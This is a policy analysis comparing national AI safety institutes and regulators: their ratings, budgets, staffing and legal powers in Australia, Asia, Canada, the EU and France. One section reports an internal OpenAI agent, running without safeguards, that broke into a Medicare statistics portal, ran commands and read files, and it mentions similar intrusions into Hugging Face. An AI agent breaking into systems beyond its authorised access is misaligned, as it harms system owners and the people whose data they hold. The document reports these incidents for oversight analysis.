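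On safety research, for example, a country reaches tier A if it has a national research institution or programme, an official report on AI safety or risk since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. It reaches S if it has both the funding and the method. A country with just the institution, the method or the report gets B, and one with only domestic papers or a part in international research gets C.

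Qiao and colleagues describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". These are the shares for the indicators most relevant to frontier risk, with a few others for comparison.

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
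| Taking part in international bodies and standards work | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Red teaming, system tests and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter |
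| Deployment controls | About a fifth |

In a sample of 24, "fewer than 40%" means nine countries at most, and a fifth means about five. Deployment controls include approval before release, required safeguards and the power to suspend or withdraw a system.

Governments have evidently got further with standards and committees than with testing. Qiao and colleagues attribute the uneven progress in safety research and red teaming to the need for specialist teams, tools built up over time and steady investment. This explanation is plausible and fits the five months of expert work behind Zero Energy, but the researchers did not count staff or compare budgets, so they did not test it.

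High-income countries were the best prepared overall, with stronger rules, safety research, evaluation and specialised bodies. The two poorer groups scored well below them and about the same as each other. The lower-middle- and low-income group was weakest on technical evaluation and accountability. But that group contains only India, which has an institute, and Egypt and Ethiopia, which have none that is publicly known, so its average probably describes none of the three well. Kenya, which would have been the most interesting case, is not in the sample.

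### What the ratings measure

The study can't show that countries with an institute are more capable than countries without one, because having an institute counts toward a country's rating.

The most obvious overlap is also the least serious. One of the seven questions about coordination and regulators is whether the country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent body. A country needs a "yes" to reach tier S, and a "yes" alone is enough for tier C, but the rules for tiers A and B don't include the question. Since the headline figures combine S and A, having an institute doesn't affect whether a country counts as having stable arrangements on that indicator.

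The overlap is much more serious for safety research. A country qualifies for tier A almost automatically if it has an institute with its own budget that has published one risk report since 2024. All nine countries with an institute are in the sample, and China presumably qualifies through its research bodies, which would put ten of the 24 in tier A. "Nearly half" can't be much more than that, so the figure may be little more than a count of institutes.

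Network membership also counts under one question about international cooperation. Network announcements are the source for three more questions, on joint research and joint evaluations, so a member that takes part in one joint exercise can receive credit under several indicators.

Income also confounds the comparison. Eight of the 13 high-income countries in the sample have an institute, compared with one of the other 11. Comparing countries with and without institutes therefore largely means comparing rich countries with poorer ones, and rich countries also have more universities, larger technology firms and better-staffed regulators.

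The ratings also reflect more than a government's own expertise in frontier risk, which is what matters here. The red-teaming questions cover whether "domestic institutions" have published results, and the sources include companies' reports on their own models. The United States therefore gets credit for what OpenAI publishes, whether or not anyone in the US government could have run the tests. A country can also reach tier B on red teaming with a legal requirement for pre-deployment assessment and some official guidance, even if no one there has tested a model. France, Germany and Italy receive credit for EU regulations that apply to them directly, so their ratings partly reflect the work of EU institutions.

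Even where a government did run a test, the ratings depend on documents and don't measure skill. The team that built Zero Energy and a team that published one modest red-team report on a chatbot would both earn a "yes" to the same question. Secrecy can also make a government seem less capable than it is, since one that tests models and publishes nothing looks the same as one that does not test. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that "no" means only that they found no evidence. The American center has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, but its older reports still count because the study accepts records from January 2024 onwards.

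Some of the study's authors have a stake in the result. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI was one of the project's three leaders, four of his colleagues there were in the writing group, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei were among the contributors. People who work at a Chinese research body therefore helped to make the judgement call about whether such bodies are "equivalent" to a national AI safety institute. But another of the leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge, and the study sets out its rules for assigning tiers and gives no country an overall score or rank. The authors' stake is a reason to check China's ratings against those rules, but it doesn't explain the finding that testing lags behind paperwork across the sample.

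A fairer comparison would stay within the high-income group, comparing the eight countries that have institutes with Germany, Israel, Italy, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would use only indicators that an institute does not help to satisfy. Deployment controls are one candidate, but a country with an active privacy regulator and nobody who understands frontier models could outscore Britain on it. Tier A requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, and an order from a data-protection regulator counts. UK AISI has no power to do any of these things.

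Measuring expertise would require a more direct test. A researcher could give officials in several countries the same evaluation report, with a setup error like Zero Energy's left unexplained, and see who notices that the error matters.

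## Institutes in Asia, the Pacific and Canada

There is no direct test of expertise, so most of the evidence about the smaller institutes comes from founding documents, budgets, staff numbers and job advertisements. These show what a government set out to build and sometimes how far it has got. Many of the figures for Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India date from around the time each institute opened. Australia's are newer and more detailed, because its industry department has released internal briefings under freedom-of-information law and senators have questioned the minister in public. Australia also belonged to the international network for a year before it announced an institute, which allows a rough comparison of the country before and after the announcement.

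### Where five governments put their institutes

Japan designed its institute to coordinate ministries. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but a council and a steering committee sit above its secretariat, giving the parts of government with an interest in AI a place to agree on a common position. This gives the institute good access to decision-makers, since the ministries that have to act on its guidance will often have had a say in it. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed the institute's work as designing evaluations, researching possible standards and coordinating with other countries. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, previously worked at IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan. An early count put the staff at about 23. The secretariat has six teams of about four people each, and a team that small could hardly spend five months on one project on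 top of its other duties.

South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. The government planned for at least 30 staff and a tentative budget of 10 to 20 billion won a year. With 30 staff, that is 330 to 670 million won per person (very roughly £175,000 to £350,000), which should cover salaries and leave some money for computing. ETRI already employs engineers and runs technical projects, so the institute did not have to start from nothing. But its staff are further from government decision-makers than their British counterparts, who now work in the prime minister's office. The Korean staff have to get their findings to a ministry before anyone can act on them.

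Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Because it is based at a university, academics can easily work on its testing methods without joining the civil service. Its budget is usually given as S$10 million a year. The Digital Trust Centre received a set-up grant of S$50 million in 2022, which comes to S$10 million a year over five years, so the budget figure is probably that old grant, which would run out in 2027, and not new money for testing frontier models.

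The Centre for Future Generations found that institutes built from scratch, such as the British one, seemed to get going faster than those that governments converted from existing bodies. Singapore is an exception, as it converted an existing body and had still red-teamed a frontier model by 2024. The Centre added that Singapore's institute has a wide remit and must balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of AI.

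Canada split the work between its industry department, which runs the institute, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds outside researchers. The budget is C$50 million over five years, from 2024 to 2029. Grants make sense for a country with strong university research in AI, because many of the best people would not apply for a government job. However, professors with grants choose their own questions and publish on an academic timetable. Grants also leave the government less money to hire its own testers.

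India's institute differs most from the British model. In October 2024 the electronics and information technology ministry consulted universities, civil society groups and companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and decided to focus on setting standards and identifying risks and harms rather than on regulation. Three months later the minister announced an institute to promote Indian research that is based on Indian datasets and reflects the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. Universities, companies and other partners carry out its projects. Its first budget was to come from ₹20 crore (200 million rupees) the government had set aside for the "Safe and Trusted" part of its national AI programme.

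This is a reasonable choice for a country with so many languages, since an institute in London is unlikely to check a model's safeguards in all of them. But it does little to help the Indian government find out whether a new model can break into a power company's network. To learn that, India would need different staff and probably a different kind of relationship with developers.

South Korea seems to be the only one of the five to provide for its institute in a general AI law. Its AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science ministry. The other four institutes are based mainly on decisions by ministers and departments, which can be made and reversed more quickly than laws, as the American center's two changes of name suggest. A law gives an institute some protection from changes by the next government but does not guarantee it adequate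 funding.

### The budgets on one scale

The table gives each budget in pounds per year and compares it with UK AISI's. The exchange rates are rounded (2 Australian dollars, 1.85 Canadian dollars, 1.7 Singapore dollars, 1,900 won or 120 rupees to the pound), so the results are approximate.

| Institute | Announced money | Per year | Compared with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year | £66 million | 100% |
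| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year (tentative) | £5–11 million | 8–16% |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | £6 million | 9% |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | £5 million | 8% |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | £4 million | 6% |
| India | ₹20 crore, with no fixed period | £2 million at most | 3% at most |
| Japan | No clear figure | Unknown | Unknown |

Even using the highest figure for South Korea, the five smaller budgets in the table total about £27 million, or two-fifths of the British institute's budget.

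At a Senate hearing in June 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia's AI safety institute had so much less money than its counterparts, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. The figures under discussion were A$120 million a year for Britain and about A$7.5 million for Australia, a ratio of 16 to 1. In July, ADM+S, an Australian university research centre that studies automated decision-making, gave figures with nearly the same ratio: about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, and A$29.4 million for the Australian one.

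In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, argues that Britain's institute got early access to a powerful model because of its larger budget. She wants Australia to spend up to A$100 million a year, which she notes is tiny beside a federal budget of A$735 billion. Money surely helps, because developers gain more from working with testers who find real problems. But the American center has agreements with most of the leading developers on a budget of $10 million a year, roughly what Korea, Singapore or Canada planned to spend. It also has the backing of the companies' own government, which Australia could not get by spending more. Raising the Australian budget to A$100 million would probably improve the institute's tests much more reliably than its access to models.

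Budgets are also a poor measure of what an institute can do, because they show how much money was allotted rather than how much was spent. Australia's institute was due to receive A$3.5 million in its first financial year, which ended in June 2026, then about A$8.8 million a year for three years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The simple average of A$7.5 million a year therefore overstates what the institute had to spend in its first year and understates the plan for the three years after that.

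Hosts may also provide resources that don't appear in the institute's budget. ETRI and Nanyang Technological University have their own laboratories, computers and researchers, and a security agency can lend its specialists. By contrast, the Canadian figure includes research grants, so less of it goes to testing than the table implies. Wages are also lower in Bengaluru than in London, so 200 million rupees pays for far more engineering time there than £2 million does in London.

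None of this helps a small institute much in building a large test, because an institute with a sixteenth of the money can't simply scale Zero Energy down to match.

### Staff and their work

Staff numbers are even patchier than budgets.

| Institute | Staff | Part in testing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 23 (early count) | Designs evaluations, and has committed to testing advanced models |
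| South Korea | At least 30 (original plan) | Does its own evaluations and red teaming |
| Singapore | No firm figure | Tests models and researches safer design |
| Canada | No firm figure | Evaluates models and funds other people's research |
| India | No single count, because partners do much of the work | Mainly research on Indian data and harms |
| Australia | No firm figure, and still recruiting in June 2026 | Planned to begin in-house testing by April 2026 |

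These totals do not separate testers from staff who write guidance, answer ministers' questions, attend network meetings and manage contracts. Japan's institute, with 23 staff and duties across many ministries, might have only a handful of people who could run an evaluation from start to finish. UK AISI's figure of more than 100 counts technical staff alone, so comparing it with Japan's 23 or Korea's 30 understates the gap in technical staff.

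Australia's plans show how thinly a small institute must spread its staff. A February 2026 briefing in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) describes four teams. One evaluates advanced AI systems, and the others track emerging risks, advise agencies, and manage relations with regulators. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, A$8.8 million would pay for about 35 people across all four teams and leave nothing for computing.

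### Australia before its institute

For the two years between the Bletchley summit and the announcement of its institute, Australia took part in international discussions of AI safety without an institute to represent it. A country like Kenya, though far poorer, is in roughly the same position today.

Australia relied first on its national science agency, CSIRO. Liming Zhu, research director of CSIRO's digital research arm, Data61, represented Australia on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments support. The Australian government's page for the report's *First key update* (2025) also credits four contributors from outside government: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. Australian researchers also took part in the network's joint tests, which covered foundation models, different languages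 and the risks of AI agents.

The industry department had some capacity of its own before there was an institute. In November 2025 officials told ministers that parts of the new institute were already "in place", including early work on monitoring risks and harms and its role in international meetings.

Australia evidently lacked testers. Its officials planned to prioritize hiring technical experts who could "begin assessing" the risks and capabilities of frontier models, and they still had to buy the computer systems for the work. Australia did have some scientific knowledge, good contacts abroad and policy staff who could brief a minister. It could follow other governments' results, and its researchers could help with a joint exercise. There is little sign that the department could have tested a new model by itself on short notice.

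A wealthy country with a good science agency can therefore learn a good deal about frontier risk without an institute. But the arrangement depended on people who had other jobs. Zhu worked for a research agency with its own programme, and the outside groups had no duty to warn ministers. It is unclear how much of what Zhu and these groups learned reached the officials responsible for, say, hospital computers.

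### Building the Australian institute

*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the founding announcement, gave the institute three jobs: evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, issued it a week before the government's National AI Plan. According to the department's *Keep Australians safe*, the plan left existing regulators in charge of AI in their own fields, with the institute to advise them. Dudley-Nicholson reports that the institute also replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was supposed to develop mandatory rules for AI. So the government initially offered the institute more or less in place of new legislation.

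Australia's institute is a branch of the industry department and has no statutory powers. The department's job advertisement for its head, *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, states that the institute is neither a regulator nor a statutory body. The post is in the lowest of the three bands of the senior executive service, so several layers of management separate the head from the minister. Findings for companies and the public mostly go through another body, the National AI Centre.

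The design of Australia's AI Safety Institute does, however, give it a way to get classified knowledge. Its advisory team is responsible for working with the intelligence agencies, and the institute's *About us* lists the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, as a technical partner alongside CSIRO. A small institute could gain a lot from that relationship if the directorate is willing to lend staff as well as give advice.

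The funding was reasonably secure. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a table the department gave to senators, confirms the A$29.8 million and the continuing funding from 2029–30. Many new government units are funded for a fixed period and then have to ask again, which makes it hard to recruit people who have other offers.

Hiring took longer. The department advertised for a head and for a Head of AI Safety Research and Testing, who would design methods for assessing frontier models and lead the daily testing work. It also sought several AI Safety Research Scientists and several AI Safety Engineers. These are the right jobs for a testing institute, but the advertisements don't show whether the department filled them.

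Kate Conroy's appointment as general manager was the only one that drew public attention. Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. She took up the role a few weeks before the June hearing, about six months after the government announced the institute. Her background is not in model evaluation, but the job advertisement had asked for someone who could balance policy, technical and outside pressures. Whether Australia can run an evaluation depends more on the head of testing, which is a separate role.

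Britain moved much faster than Australia. It set up its institute to work like a start-up inside government, and the Centre for Future Generations found that within 81 days of getting its leadership, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. Australia used ordinary public service recruitment and procurement, which officials warned from the outset would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. The public service rules protect against favouritism and conflicts of interest, a real concern when candidates may come from the companies being tested, but they are a handicap in a field where the strongest models change every few months.

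In November 2025 the department expected to have in-house frontier testing working by 30 April 2026. On 25 May the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which covers the agreement with UK AISI, still described the Australian institute as "currently being established". At the June hearing Ayres told senators that its staff were "beginning their work". The institute may have had some testing capacity by then, but it was clearly not finished. Ayres also compared its place in a department with the Canadian arrangement and with the British one, which ended a month later.

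### What Australia's agreements provide

While its AI safety institute was still recruiting, the Australian government signed three agreements to get help from other countries. The first was with Canada, on 5 March 2026. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) commits the two countries' industry departments to cooperate through their institutes. The agreement with Britain is probably more valuable, because a new team can learn a lot from the mistakes of a more experienced one. It covers sharing information on new capabilities and risks and on the best ways to test AI systems.

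The third agreement, from 1 April, was with Anthropic. The relevant clause of the department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's. It has no legal effect, does not promise access to a model before or after release, and does not mention evaluations. Much of the rest of the memorandum concerns economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups and skills.

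Anthropic and the Australian government also seem to have wanted different things from their agreement. Anthropic (2026) called working with the safety institute "central" to it. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that the company would share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with the American, British and Japanese institutes. But the department's briefing for ministers before they met Anthropic's chief executive, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), listed encouraging the company to invest in Australia as the first aim.

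One department is seeking investment from a developer while hosting the people who are supposed to test its models. Wanting investment is not improper, and a company with offices and staff in the country may be easier to deal with. But the arrangement also shows why we learn so little by counting agreements. Japan and Australia each have one with Anthropic, but whether either gets access to unreleased models depends on what the company chooses to do under it. It is less clear what, if anything, developers have promised Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea.

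### The OpenAI intrusion

The institute's first public test came from an accident on 19 June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, operates the portal. The agent was running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. On the portal's server, it ran commands, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

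Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia | 83 |
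| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia, and it had known about the intrusion for at least 29 of them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it had responded badly, as Smalley and Greig (2026) also reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Even an excellent institute in Canberra would not have discovered the intrusion sooner unless it had been watching that server.

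In the nine days after the email, Services Australia treated it as an ordinary report of a software flaw. Its staff checked the flaw, called in penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and began repairs, all before the AI Safety Institute had heard about it. This was competent cybersecurity work. But the email also contained the news that an AI model had broken into a government system during a developer's own internal work, and there is little sign that anyone treated this as urgent in the first few days.

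The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reached a similar view. It found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

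This looks very much like the failure that Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. The people who received the information could use the part that fell within their expertise, but recognising the rest required someone who followed frontier AI. By September, such a person would have known that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and would have seen the resemblance at once. The government employed people whose job was to know this, but they weren't on the list of people to call.

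The case complicates the arguments both for and against national institutes. Australia had an institute, but for nine days it made no difference. The institute was only months old and still hiring, as supporters can point out, but more evaluators would not have fixed this problem. An agreed rule to send any report involving an AI agent to the institute the same day would have fixed it and cost almost nothing. Cohen and Levinthal's warning about gatekeepers also applies here.

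The institute's contribution after 19 September is less clear. The review's executive summary does not mention it, and its call for better information sharing refers instead to "technical agencies" and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The first recommendation is closer contact with AI developers, including secondments and staff exchanges. That would help the institute in particular, because Australian officials could learn how frontier companies test their models by testing alongside them. The second is to keep encouraging those companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, on the theory that this gives the government more leverage. It could easily reduce that leverage instead, if ministers become reluctant to upset a large employer.

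After the incident, Albanese announced plans on 10 November for a regulator and for mandatory standards that would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

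If the law passes, Australia will have a legal right to test models, which UK AISI lacks, and will have kept testing separate from enforcement. That would fix the weakest point in the Anthropic agreement, at least on paper. A company could still decide not to offer a model in Australia, a fairly small market, and the law's effect will depend heavily on whether it covers models before their release.

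The law would also make a staff shortage more serious. An institute that isn't ready can decline to test a model unnoticed under a voluntary system, but under the new law a company might hand over a model and wait for a competent assessment. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the independent testers, "Where are those people in the plan?" The government set the institute's budget a year earlier, when the institute's only job was to advise.

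## How the European Union, France and China organise the work

The European Union's AI Office, a regulator with a safety unit, already has the kind of legal power over frontier models that Australia hopes to create in 2027. France and China built on existing laboratories and agencies. All three arrangements differ from UK AISI, which has its own large team of testers and no laws to enforce.

### What the AI Office can demand

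The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". That legal term covers the same dangers as frontier risk, plus harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The duties began in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only ask companies to show that they were complying. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

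- **Documents (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts that the Act provides for. The developer must give access through an API (the connection that other software uses to reach a model) or by other means, including source code.
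- **Changes (Article 93).** The office can require a developer to reduce a risk. In the extreme case it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

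So far the office has started with milder measures. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the preferred first tool, with the formal powers in reserve. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An open letter that month urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that it had not publicly taken those steps.

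The powers also have a gap in pre-release testing, where UK AISI is strongest. The Act generally exempts testing that a developer does before releasing a model. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), this made enforcement unclear when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the office may hear about a model early, but this doesn't guarantee that it can test the model early. UK AISI got to test GPT-6.2 Astra early without any legal power.

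The size of the gap depends on what counts as putting a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines include a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A firm reading of that rule would cover some models that companies use internally but do not sell. The Act does not cover military uses, as the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

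### The AI Office's staff

The office has grown quickly, but most of its staff do not work on frontier models. One of its other teams promotes AI and robotics research.

| Date | Whole office | Staff closest to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act as a whole |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
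| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in safety and 34 in compliance |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 40 in the safety unit |

The earliest figures come from the European Business Review. The July figures come from a Commission official, as reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for July, but the differences are small enough to ignore.

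It is harder to say how many of these people could run a test. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of parliament that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Most of 40 is at least 21, so the useful comparison is between 21 to 40 people in the unit and more than 100 at UK AISI. The office's total of 140 makes the two bodies look much closer in size than they are.

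Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explained in autumn 2025 why the office found it hard to hire. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed. That is good pay by the standards of most European jobs, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025.

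The office attracted some strong people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But more than a year after its launch, it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, who was supposed to evaluate models.

Since then the office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it meant to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, but it had 145 the following July. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. Soares found that these still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil reported them as an expansion already under way. Even if all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at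 least 200. Some of the new posts could also stay empty, because adding posts does not solve the problems of pay, nationality and slow recruitment.

Since 27 July 2026 the office has also had sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same developer as their underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That seems to include chatbots as well as the models they run on.

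### Buying tests from outside

The Commission is short of testers, so it pays outside contractors to build the tests. Its tender for technical help with AI safety was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six parts cover one kind of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader effects on society. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents. The cyberattack part was worth about €2 million, and the CBRN and loss-of-control parts about €1.8 million each.

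The European Commission's *Belgija*, a Lithuanian listing of the tender notice, describes the contractors' work. They run workshops with the AI Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what level of risk should cause alarm. They build new tests that only the Commission can see, so developers cannot train models to pass them. They also adapt public tests, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, brief the office on new developments, and carry out red teaming and uplift studies on request.

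FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, is leading the three-year work on CBRN weapons, according to its own *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk. Three subcontractors provide further specialist work. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the part on social effects.

This is a sensible way around the hiring rules, because a contractor can employ a biologist of any nationality at any salary. SecureBio (2026) had already won a similar contract from the American center, so the EU is getting experience that the center helped pay for. But the two may now share blind spots about how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so Thurnherr's worry about a research monoculture applies to contractors as much as to institutes.

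The tender is also small, at about €3 million a year if all six parts run for three years, or roughly 4% of UK AISI's budget. Much of what the contractors learn stays with them, so the office builds less absorptive capacity than it would by doing the work itself.

SaferAI's advocacy also raises an awkward question about its independence. The organisation helped to organise a public appeal for the Commission to use its new powers, and its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, described the message as "use the powers, actively and early". That position is respectable, but a company facing a fine would surely bring it up if SaferAI had worked on the test.

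### Having the power to demand a model but not the people to test it

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model can break into company networks by itself, and demands access under Article 92.

The office first has to know what to ask for. It needs a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, enough tokens for long attempts, and probably some record of what the model was doing at each step. If a request leaves these out, the company could comply by providing little more than the product anyone can buy.

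An office with access to a model also needs a test that is hard enough. Zero Energy took five months to build, so an office that starts building after it gets access may finish after the next model has come out. Its contractors could have a test ready if they guessed the right threat a year earlier.

Someone also has to interpret the result. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the test software is faulty or because it was allowed too few tokens, and it may succeed because the network was easier than intended. UK AISI can publish a result with a note about a setup error and let readers discount it. But a regulator that wants to restrict a model has to defend its result against a company with far more engineers, possibly in court, where the company's lawyers would raise the same setup error.

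The safety team is also small for the number of companies involved. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The team has 38 people, or about 1.4 per company, and they have to cover several kinds of risk. Touzet recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. With five developers, the office would have seven or eight people for each.

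Without enough testers, the office has to rely mainly on what companies write about themselves. The open letter that Uuk describes points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check declarations such as those on computing use and evaluation results.

Still, reading company documents is very useful when the reader has a legal right to ask follow-up questions. A safety team with a technical majority should be able to recognise a weak evaluation even when it can't run a better one. The office is probably closest to a strong version of the small interpreting team from the worked example, with access to material that most governments never see. That makes it much better informed than a country with no experts, but it could still miss a danger that the developer had missed or played down.

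The Centre for Future Generations suggested in 2024 that the AI Office should stick to enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps as part of a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory. A new institution could set its own pay scales and nationality rules, as UK AISI does. But it would take years to set up and would meanwhile compete with the office for the same few people.

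### France's INESIA

France already had people who could do parts of the work, so its government joined them together. On 31 January 2025 it created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, without giving it a legal existence of its own. The institute has four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national computing research institute
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
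- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly steer France's institute. Its founding brief covers systemic risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and tests of the performance and reliability of models. ActuIA describes its purpose as coordinating national efforts.

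Inria and LNE had already set up their evaluation centre in July 2024 to develop new tests, provide the computing infrastructure to run them and organise a regular evaluation campaign, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The involvement of LNE, a measurement laboratory, is unusual among the institutes. Measurement laboratories have expertise in making test results repeatable, which is a weak point in AI evaluation, but this is a different skill from breaking into a network.

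The AI Office is weakest on national security, which belongs to the EU's member states, so the Commission has to rely on them for most secret intelligence about attackers. INESIA is strongest in this area because France's cybersecurity agency is a full member and the office that steers the institute reports to the prime minister. If a French evaluation found something alarming about cyberattacks, the people who had to act on it would already be involved. This structure makes a delay like Australia's after the Medicare intrusion less likely.

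It is less clear who in France would set other work aside to test a new model. Inria's researchers have their own research programmes and ANSSI is responsible for national cybersecurity, so INESIA's priorities compete with those of its four parent bodies. The director of a dedicated institute can move ten people onto a new problem the same day, while a coordinator like INESIA has to ask its parent bodies for staff.

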